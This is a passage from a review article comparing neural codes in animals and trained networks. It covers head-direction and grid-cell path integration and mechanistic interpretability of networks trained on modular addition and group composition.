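| Both kinds of shifter | Bump stays in place | Not tested |

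The drift while the head is still indicates that both kinds of shifter push all the time and normally cancel each other out. The failures during turns match the effect of inhibiting shifters in the fly.

The trained network and the fly agree in topology, tuning, wiring and response to lesions, although the comparison is largely qualitative. Shifters in the fly connect one to one with compass neurons, whereas each trained shifter excites many compass units. The inhibition from trained shifters had no known counterpart in the fly when Cueva and colleagues reported it. The balance of cell types also depended on the training data, with faster turns producing more shifters and fewer compass units. There may be few good ways for a network to track a single angle, in which case this agreement would be weak evidence of agreement on harder tasks.

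### Conjunctive cells and their connections

Conjunctive cells, whose firing depends on both position and heading, are the brain's candidate shifters for position. *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells* (Si, Romani and Tsodyks, 2014) states that these cells occur in layers III, V and VI of the rat entorhinal cortex and that their firing also varies with running speed. Attractor models predict that a conjunctive cell tuned to east excites ordinary grid cells whose firing fields lie slightly east of its own.

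Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, looked for these connections in 16 rats. They compared the spike times of 1,421,107 pairs of neurons and counted a pair as probably connected if one cell consistently fired within a few milliseconds after the other. Of the 49,091 pairs that could link a conjunctive cell to an ordinary grid cell, 188 met this criterion.

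For 85 connected pairs, the researchers measured how far the second cell's lattice was displaced from the first's. The average displacement was 26 per cent of the lattice spacing. Its direction differed from the conjunctive cell's preferred direction by 0.4 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 55 degrees. The predicted offset is therefore clear across the population but unreliable for any one pair. Dorrell and Whittington call the result "a ringing endorsement" of the attractor model.

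The evidence is weaker for path integration than for the wiring. In each cycle of the theta rhythm, the position decoded from the grid cells swept about 20 centimetres outwards from the rat, alternately to the left and right of its head direction. Some sweeps reached places the rat had never visited. The conjunctive cells followed this alternating direction more closely than they followed head direction. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* reproduces the sweeps with an attractor network in which conjunctive cells supply the shifted input. The circuit evidently can move the activity bump, but the movement that Vollan and colleagues measured best is a rapid scan of the surroundings. The same connections may also move the bump more slowly to keep up with the rat, but the spike timing doesn't establish this.

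### Disrupting grid cells in mice

*Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing* (Gill, Ancau and colleagues, 2017) describes the most selective intervention. The researchers removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate, from the region behind the hippocampus that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid-cell firing but left the other spatially selective cells in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus unaffected, and the mice became worse at path integration.

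A less selective experiment shows roughly how large such a deficit can be. In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease*, mice left a refuge, found a food pellet in complete darkness and had to return. The experiment measured how often a mouse's first contact with the wall was at the refuge.

| Age group | Alzheimer's-model mice | Control mice |
|---|---|---|
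| Young | 38% (12 mice) | 58% (10 mice) |
| Adult | 29% (9 mice) | 57% (8 mice) |

The adults' success rate was about half that of the controls. But the researchers measured grid cells and homing in different animals, and the disease model affects more than grid cells, so they can't attribute the whole loss to grid cells.

Recordings also link grid cells to path integration, though less simply than the lesions do. *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* (Clark and Nolan, 2024) reports that grid firing in mice is sometimes anchored to the task environment and sometimes tracks distance travelled independently of it. Anchored firing was associated with successful path integration. Recordings in darkness are harder to reconcile with the integrator account. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*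 (Chen, Manson and colleagues, 2016) reports that mice in familiar places without light had disrupted grid patterns even when their head-direction cells still carried good information. An integrator as accurate as Burak and Fiete's simulation would have kept its lattice for minutes. In earlier experiments that Burak and Fiete cite, grid patterns remained fairly accurate in the dark for about 10 minutes, but smells and surfaces may have helped.

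None of the lesion results show whether grid cells add up the animal's movements or only pass on a total computed by other cells. An animal without working grid cells would get lost either way, because the total would never reach the cells that guide its behaviour.

### Band units in trained path integrators

Results from trained networks make this alternative worth considering. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained the architecture of Sorscher and colleagues, with 4,096 recurrent units and centre-surround place-cell targets, in three environments. The place cells had different preferred locations in each. The researchers sorted the trained units into 18 clusters by their activity and found three clusters, with 604 units in total, whose joint activity formed a torus in all three environments. These units mostly resembled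 band cells, with striped rather than hexagonal maps.

They then compared these with the 604 units that had the highest grid scores. Only 56 units were in both sets, fewer than the 89 or so expected from random selection. The high-scoring units did not form a torus or any other simple shape.

To test what each set did, the researchers silenced units by setting all their incoming weights to zero, then measured the position error after 20 steps. Silencing high-scoring units raised the error about as much as silencing random ones, while silencing units from the torus raised it much more. The torus survived the loss of 50 of its units, though one of its holes weakened. When the researchers silenced 200, the torus broke down and the network lost almost all of its ability to path-integrate, whereas silencing 200 random units left the torus intact.

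Silencing the high-scoring hexagonal units produced an error that stayed almost flat along the path, whereas errors from a faulty integrator build up. This fits the suggestion by Schøyen and colleagues that these units help convert the network's state into place-cell activity, which doesn't involve memory. Two small clusters of units active near the walls also mattered for accuracy, so the band units may not do all the integration.

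Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced how information flows through a trained network by pruning connections between groups of units. Velocity reached the band units first, band and grid units then integrated it together, and the grid units output the position. From this, they built a model circuit in which each set of band cells forms a ring attractor that feeds the grid cells.

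The matrices that update position split into a separate rotation for each wave, which suggests why training might find this arrangement. A set of band units carries a single wave, so it can work like the heading circuit, with distance across the stripes in place of the angle turned. Two such sets with stripes in different directions give the two angles of a torus. A hexagonal unit mixes three waves, so its activity can be a sum of band activity passed through a threshold. Band and grid populations can therefore have the same topology and irreps but differ in tuning and mechanism.

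Some networks have no hexagonal units. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes one that path-integrates without grid cells, which shows that path integration can use other spatial codes. The paper argues that this result doesn't exclude a role for grid cells in brains.

### Band and grid circuits with equal numbers of neurons

Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, compared three hand-built circuits. One had only band cells, one had only grid cells, and in the third, band cells fed into grid cells. Each had five modules and a total of 225, 400, 625 or 900 neurons. All three received the same noisy velocities on random walks of 1,200 steps, repeated with 30 random seeds.

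The band circuit was more accurate than the grid circuit at every size. With 225 or 400 neurons, the grid circuit's errors were roughly ten times larger, and it needed 900 neurons to approach the accuracy of the band circuit with 225. With 400 or more neurons, the combined circuit's accuracy was between the other two.

Most of the difference probably comes from how finely each circuit can divide an angle. A ring needs one row of cells for each angle, but a sheet needs a cell for every combination of two angles. Dividing the neurons among the modules and populations that Chu and colleagues describe gives these sizes:

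| Total neurons | Cells around each band ring | Cells along each side of a grid sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 400 | 13 or 14 | 4 |
| 625 | about 21 | 5 |
| 900 | 30 | 6 |

A sheet three cells wide can hardly hold an activity bump, let alone move it smoothly. The two circuits with comparable errors are the largest grid circuit and the smallest band circuit, and the grid circuit has nearly as many cells per angle as the band circuit.

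The comparison therefore shows that bands need few neurons, which would matter to a network under pressure to use few units. It is weaker evidence about rats, whose modules have thousands of grid cells each. In Burak and Fiete's noise-free simulations, a sheet of 1,600 neurons was enough for a clean lattice over the full 20-minute path. Chu and colleagues also set each circuit's sensitivity to velocity using the 900-neuron version and kept that setting for the smaller versions, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

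The researchers propose that grid cells are useful because they represent distance. In a separate experiment, they trained feedforward networks to reproduce the distances between nearby places. Networks trained on straight-line distance developed more hexagonal units, while those trained on Manhattan distance (the sum of the east–west and north–south distances) developed more striped ones.

Their comparison of hand-built codes is less persuasive. They conclude that bands at right angles represent Manhattan distance, but for the band code alone, they measured distance in each module and added the results, which builds in the Manhattan rule. If distance is measured across the whole population, a code made of two equal waves at right angles changes by the same amount for small steps of equal length in any direction, as the earlier calculation of conformal isometry showed.

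### Telling an integrator from a readout

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and standard trained networks seem to path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms. Alternatively, neuroscientists may have overstated the role of grid cells, and band cells may do the integrating in brains too. In 2012, Krupic and colleagues reported band cells in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum that could fill this role.

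The first reading currently has better support, though the evidence is indirect. Conjunctive cells have the tuning and, on average, the connections that a grid-cell integrator needs, and there is no comparable wiring evidence that band cells in mammals form rings with their own shifters. Hexagonal units may also stay out of the integration in trained networks for a reason that may not apply to brains, since training on place-cell targets favours hexagonal units that shape the output whether or not they help update position over time. However, existing lesion results are also compatible with grid cells as a readout. The same is true of the loss of grid patterns after researchers inactivate the anterior thalamus, which *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model* lists among several such results. Inactivation removes the heading signal, which grid cells might receive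 directly or through band cells.

Chu and colleagues propose cutting the self-motion inputs to one cell type at a time. If band cells are the integrators, cutting the inputs to grid cells should hardly affect navigation in the dark, while cutting those to band cells should severely impair it.

A more direct test would be to silence the conjunctive cells for a few seconds while an animal walks in the dark, and record the ordinary grid cells. If conjunctive cells move the bump, it should stop following the animal but remain intact, as the heading bump did when Cueva and colleagues cut both kinds of shifter. If band cells drive the grid cells, the bump should keep moving with the animal. Conjunctive and band cells both occur in the parasubiculum, so silencing the whole area could stop either mechanism, and the experimenters would have to select cells by their tuning.

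Silencing the ordinary grid cells mid-journey would test whether they store the running total. If they do, the position they represent should be wrong when their activity returns, and the animal should miss its refuge. If band cells store it, the grid cells should represent the correct position once they recover. A permanent lesion can't make this distinction, and it also gives other cells time to compensate, a problem Schøyen and colleagues raise about such experiments. The animal must have no landmark, scent or wall to guide it during the test, since any of these could restore the correct position under either hypothesis.

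## Reverse-engineered networks trained on modular addition and other groups

Researchers can read every weight of a small trained network, remove any part of it and run it again in seconds. Modular addition should therefore be one of the easiest tasks for testing whether systems with similar codes also share a mechanism. Several research teams have worked out in detail how networks perform modular addition, but they still disagree about how many algorithms the networks learn, partly because they describe algorithms at different levels.

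### How a network adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that adds two numbers modulo 113. An embedding converts each number into a list of 128 values. An attention layer combines information from the two lists, and 512 hidden units with ReLU activations process the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

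The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to generalise to the rest. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Let $p$ be the modulus and let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ be the angle per unit at frequency $k$. For a few frequencies, the embedding places each number on a circle, so $a$ becomes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. Let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the two numbers. The attention layer and hidden units multiply their sines and cosines and combine the products:

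$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

These are the entries of the product of two rotation matrices, as in the clock example. For each candidate answer $c$, the values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, which the network stores in its output weights. A weighted sum is therefore enough to rotate the result back by $c$, and adding up the frequencies gives the score:

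$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. For other answers, the waves are out of step and partly cancel.

If $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1, 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The formulas give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, the point on the circle that stands for 1. The candidates score as follows.

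| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer the highest score, 1, but the next-highest scores are 0.62. Using all three frequencies widens the gap from 0.38 to 3.5.

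Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With modulus 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

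### Testing the circuit by ablation

Several measurements match this description. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained over 85 per cent of the variance. The formula for $S(c)$, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

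Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed components and measured the effect on the loss, because a good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the fitted parts. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units' activity with the fitted sines and cosines | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the part of that activity that depends on $a + b$ | Falls by 77% |
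| Keep only the ten directions that the output should read (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the logits | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything else from the logits | Falls by 70% |

The loss was already only about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the percentage falls are small in absolute terms. But they show that the parts the account leaves out were not helping the network.

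The same ablations show that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

The circuit also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image-generating network, which receives its numbers as pictures, encodes them as periodic features and combines these features using trigonometric identities.

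### Matrices in place of rotations

The formulas above work because rotation matrices form a representation of the cyclic group. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use the same method for any finite group, with matrices of irreps in place of rotations. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives candidate $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right) = \operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

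where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when $c = ab$. For a rotation, it is twice the cosine of the angle, so modular addition is a special case.

Their main example was a network with one layer of 128 hidden units and no attention, trained to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. It used two irreps. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard irrep comes from using each permutation to rearrange five coordinate axes. The direction in which all five coordinates are equal never changes, and the remaining four dimensions form the irrep.

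The sign and standard irreps accounted for almost all the variance of the embeddings. The network used seven hidden units for the sign irrep and 119 for the standard irrep, and two were always off. Removing the part of the hidden activity that carried the standard irrep's product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, far worse than guessing. Replacing the hidden activity with the exact entries of the product matrices lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

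The researchers then repeated the analysis for seven groups:

- the cyclic groups of order 113 and 118
- the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides
- all permutations of five objects and all permutations of six
- the even permutations of five objects

The researchers trained both a transformer and a simpler network without attention on each group, using four random seeds. For every group and network type, the irreps that a network used explained at least 94 per cent of the variance in its input embeddings, averaged over seeds. But in transformers trained on the cyclic group of order 118, keeping only the predicted components raised the average loss from almost zero to 0.26, compared with 4.8 for random guessing.

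To see whether networks consistently learned the same irreps, Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 more on permutations of five objects, changing only the random seed. Most used two irreps, typically the sign and standard ones, but some used more. The other four-dimensional irrep and both five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. Transformers consistently used fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. The networks also learned irreps in different orders, although the sign irrep usually came first.

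Based on these results, Chughtai and colleagues argued for weak universality and against strong universality, because the networks appeared to use the same method but not the same set of irreps.

### The same networks explained by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and disputed even the shared method. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of the sign irrep.

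Shuffles of five cards illustrate their explanation. Consider a neuron that tests whether two shuffles, one after the other, move the card in position 1 to position 5. It assigns the first shuffle a value that depends only on where that card goes: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves a card from some position to position 5, and the neuron assigns this shuffle the negative of that starting position's value. The two values sum to zero exactly when the first shuffle moves the card to that starting position.

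A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave position 1 alone. Composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that send the card in position 1 to the same place. If the neuron's two values add up to a positive number, the combined shuffle can't belong to the coset that the neuron tests for, and the neuron lowers the scores of all answers in that coset. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing positions identify the permutation.

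Stander and colleagues matched each neuron to the subgroup whose cosets best accounted for it, searching all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects and all 1,455 for six. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the few neurons that didn't fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

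They also tested the coset account's predictions about which changes to the networks would matter. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100 per cent. However, a network that multiplied matrices would respond in the same way, because flipping the sign of one factor flips the sign of the product, and flipping both leaves it unchanged.

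Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues regard this as evidence for the coset explanation that the matrix-multiplication explanation can't account for. But $|x| = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, where the ReLU's input $x$ is a sum of separate contributions from the network's two inputs. If the output depends only on the part of the activity that carries the product, as Chughtai and colleagues found, the replacement roughly doubles the useful signal, so their matrix-multiplication account also predicts a lower loss.

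The output scores don't distinguish the accounts either. The number of cards that a candidate answer $c$ sends to the same place as the true product $ab$ is the number of position tests on which the two agree. It also equals 1 plus the trace of the standard irrep's matrix for $abc^{-1}$, so counting shared cosets and computing traces rank the candidates identically.

The two accounts make different predictions about single neurons. If neurons carry matrix entries, their inputs can mix the entries of one irrep in any proportion and take many different values. If they detect cosets, each input takes one value per coset, but it can combine several irreps, because functions that are constant on cosets often do. Stander and colleagues also found neurons tied to the same subgroup that concentrated on one irrep in some runs and a different irrep in others. These count as two circuits if classified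 by irrep but as one if classified by subgroup.

### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each neuron both uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets. They describe the neurons' more specific structure using a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only rearrange. For the standard irrep of the permutations of five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object.

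The circuit has a neuron, or several, for every pair of vectors $u$ and $u'$ in the set. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the pair contributes

$$-\,u^{\mathsf T}\rho(z)\,u'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left[u^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)\,v - v^{\mathsf T}\rho(y)\,u'\right]$$

to the score of candidate $z$. The vector $v$ is the same for all pairs. In the card example, its entries are the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so all 25 position tests must use the same five values. The coset account doesn't require this, and it is the reason the circuit works.

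This follows from comparing two values for each of the five cards under any candidate answer: the value of the position where the first shuffle puts the card, and the value of the position from which the second shuffle would have to pick it up for the candidate to be right. Over all five cards, both lists contain the same five values, so if they don't match card by card, the pick-up value must be the smaller one for at least one card. The neuron for that card is then active and lowers the candidate's score. The correct answer gets no such penalty because its values match for every card.

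| Account | A neuron's input | How the neurons work together |
|---|---|---|
| Irreps (Chughtai and colleagues) | Any mixture of one irrep's matrix entries | Together they compute the product matrix |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | One value per coset, with one or more irreps | Each rules out answers in one coset |
| Finite vector sets (Wu and colleagues) | One value per coset, with one irrep | Every pair of vectors has a neuron, and all pairs share the same values |

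Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealised version of the network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network's scores, then sets an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be correct wherever the lead exceeds this limit. The program never assumes that the explanation is true, so the proven minimum is still valid when the explanation is poor, but it is low.

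Trying every input also proves a network's accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy with less computation. The idealised circuit's score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so checking one input pair is equivalent to checking all 14,400.

| Method, on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
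|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Finite vector sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |

The average was 50.4 per cent because the vector-set explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the network actually differed from the explanation, because $v$ varied between neurons or some pairs were missing. They suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in the way a numerical integral does. Yip and colleagues had found something similar in modular addition.

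A guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account describes these neurons correctly but leaves many weights unspecified, and the program has to assume the worst case for those. The failures did show that half the networks contained something the researchers had not understood, although every network had passed the earlier tests for irreps and cosets. The interventions had been less informative, because they gave qualitatively similar results when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have used the coset algorithm as described.

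Their account also explains why networks in the 50-seed experiment learned the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional irrep, whose matrices are the same size. The smallest vector set for the standard irrep has five members, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten, so its circuit needs 100. Across all the irreps, the size of the smallest set is a better predictor than dimension of how often networks learn an irrep.

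### The Clock and the Pizza

Work on modular addition soon produced an apparent counterexample to universality. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported that similar networks often used a different method, which they called the "Pizza".

The Pizza starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With $E_a$ and $E_b$ as the points for $a$ and $b$, the average is

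$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

On a twelve-hour clock, the average of the arrows for 7 and 8 points to 7.5. Doubling that angle gives 15, which is 3 o'clock, the correct sum. Hidden units can approximate the doubling because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The Pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need the Clock algorithm's step of multiplying the inputs.

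Two points on opposite sides of a circle average to its centre, so averaging cannot distinguish the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 on a clock. The Pizza multiplies each frequency's score by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, which is small for nearly opposite points. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factors are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. The correct answer scores 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.22. Without these factors, the scores would be 3 and −0.5. Using several frequencies especially helps a Pizza, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency can be close together at another.

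Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention gave both inputs fixed, equal weight with one whose attention could learn.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to the two inputs (1 if identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Share of variation in the correct answer's score unrelated to $a - b$ | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

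The Pizza formula predicts the pattern in the first column. When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, this formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Most networks with circular embeddings fell clearly into one class or the other, and the transition was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks.

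Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular only if none of its four main directions of variation mixed frequencies, so some of the networks that failed this test may still have used a few Fourier modes. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

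### One algorithm and one family of codes

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They trained transformers of both designs and simpler networks, using one to four layers and many settings. In nearly every first-layer neuron, the input was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. Replacing neurons with fitted waves generally preserved accuracy. Fitting the neurons in deeper transformer layers also required waves in $a + b$.

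A neuron with such an input is active for numbers that are close together on its circle. On a twelve-hour clock at frequency 4, hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 sit at the same point, so a neuron responds to them equally, and they form an exact coset. At frequency 5, no two hours coincide, but 10, 3 and 8 are neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to an exact or approximate coset, and the cosets for several frequencies have only the correct answer in common. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, except that the frequencies don't have to divide the modulus.

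The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random for modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$ (here just a number between 0 and 1), the correct answer leads every rival by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the top score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, six frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth with 90 per cent probability. The required number grows only logarithmically with the modulus, as did the number of frequencies that transformers and networks with trainable embeddings learned. When the modulus was 66, all the network designs tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

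Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learned about $n/2$ frequencies, nearly all that exist, rather than the small set that the abstract algorithm specifies, though their neurons still detect approximate cosets. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

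Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extended the comparison from algorithms to codes. At frequency $k$, each first-layer neuron receives approximately $\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)$, where the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ vary between neurons. They proved that the relation between the two phases determines the shape of the population's states. If every neuron has $\phi = \psi$, the states depend only on the sum of the two arrows and fill a disc. If the phases vary independently, the states form a torus. The states can't form the circle that the Clock requires at this point in either case, because the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ doesn't depend on $a + b$ alone.

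They tested this on the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the states formed the same disc. Neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close on the circle, a dependence on $a - b$ that had distinguished the Pizza from the Clock.

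Hundreds of further networks gave similar results. In both kinds of transformer, the two phases were nearly always close. The phase distributions of the two kinds differed by 0.024 on a scale where identical distributions score 0, a small but statistically significant difference. A simpler network that adds its embeddings differed from the transformers by 0.10 and 0.12.

Networks that kept the two embeddings separate formed a torus instead. This is a clear disagreement by the topological standard, since a disc has none of the torus's holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, but this criterion is generous, since a projection can eliminate every hole in a shape. The networks agreed better at the output, where the logits of all the designs formed an approximate circle or a ring.

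### Choosing a level of description

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency about equally, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from analysing multiplication with the Fourier modes of addition. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication, so they are all powers of a single number and can be multiplied by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, they are all powers of 3. Since 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1, and the exponents add modulo 6. In the Fourier modes of this group, the networks use only a few frequencies and add exponents in the same way that networks trained on addition add numbers.

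That disagreement ended once the analysts used the irreps of the right group. The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza hasn't been resolved this way, because the measurements on both sides can be correct.

| What one compares | Clock and Pizza networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| Family of irreps | Same: a few Fourier modes |
| Particular frequencies | Vary between networks |
| Code at the first hidden layer | Nearly the same disc |
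| Final scores | Depend strongly on $a - b$ only in the Pizza |
| Abstract algorithm | Same: combine approximate cosets |

The shared disc is strong evidence against the original account of how the two differ, in which the Clock adds the angles before its activity reaches the hidden units. But the final scores, which Zhong and colleagues measured across whole networks, still differ. Something after the first layer's input, or in the way the frequencies combine, must produce those differences.

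The abstract algorithm predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a new modulus, whatever the network's design. Predicting which sums will fail if the network loses a frequency also requires knowing whether it behaves like a Pizza, because a Pizza's errors should concentrate on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the remaining circles. Repairing or pruning a particular network also requires knowing its frequencies, which differ even between networks that are otherwise alike.

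## Proofs about how training finds irreducible representations

Training a network on modular addition produces irreps, even though nothing in the data or loss function refers to them. Since 2023, theorists have proved several results about why this happens. The most detailed ones follow the weights from their random starting values, and one gives a formula for the order in which a network learns irreps. Most of these proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, but a 2026 result extends them to recurrent networks and to the shifts of a plane, the group that grid cells track.

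### Invariance and large margins

A network is invariant to a group if transforming its input by any group element leaves its output unchanged. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions the weights of an invariant network must be irreducible representations, up to a linear transformation.

To illustrate the argument with the clock, suppose a unit has one complex weight for each of the twelve hours, and the network's output stays the same when its input pattern shifts by an hour. Shifting the input one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. The theorem assumes that weights of equal size that compute the same function can differ only by a rotation, here multiplication by a complex number $u$ of length 1. Each weight must then be $u$ times the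 one before it. Twelve steps return to the first weight, so $u^{12} = 1$, and the weights form a Fourier mode. In a non-commutative group, unitary matrices take the place of $u$.

The result needs no assumptions about the training data. Even if a network is only approximately invariant and its weights are only nearly orthonormal, an analyst can recover the group's whole multiplication table from the weights. But the theorem assumes the network is already invariant, so it doesn't explain how training produces that invariance. It is also an awkward fit for grid cells, which Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues mention as an example, because a code for position has to change when the animal moves. Any invariance to movement would have to arise downstream of that code.

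Morwani and colleagues (2023) looked instead at the margin, which is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. According to Marchetti and colleagues in *Sequential Group Composition*, Morwani's team showed that Fourier solutions to modular addition maximize the margin, and extended the analysis to other finite groups whose irreps are all real. Continued training on a classification loss tends to widen the margin relative to the size of the weights, so this result helps explain why training might end at irreps, but it doesn't predict which irreps the network learns first.

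### Dormant and active neurons

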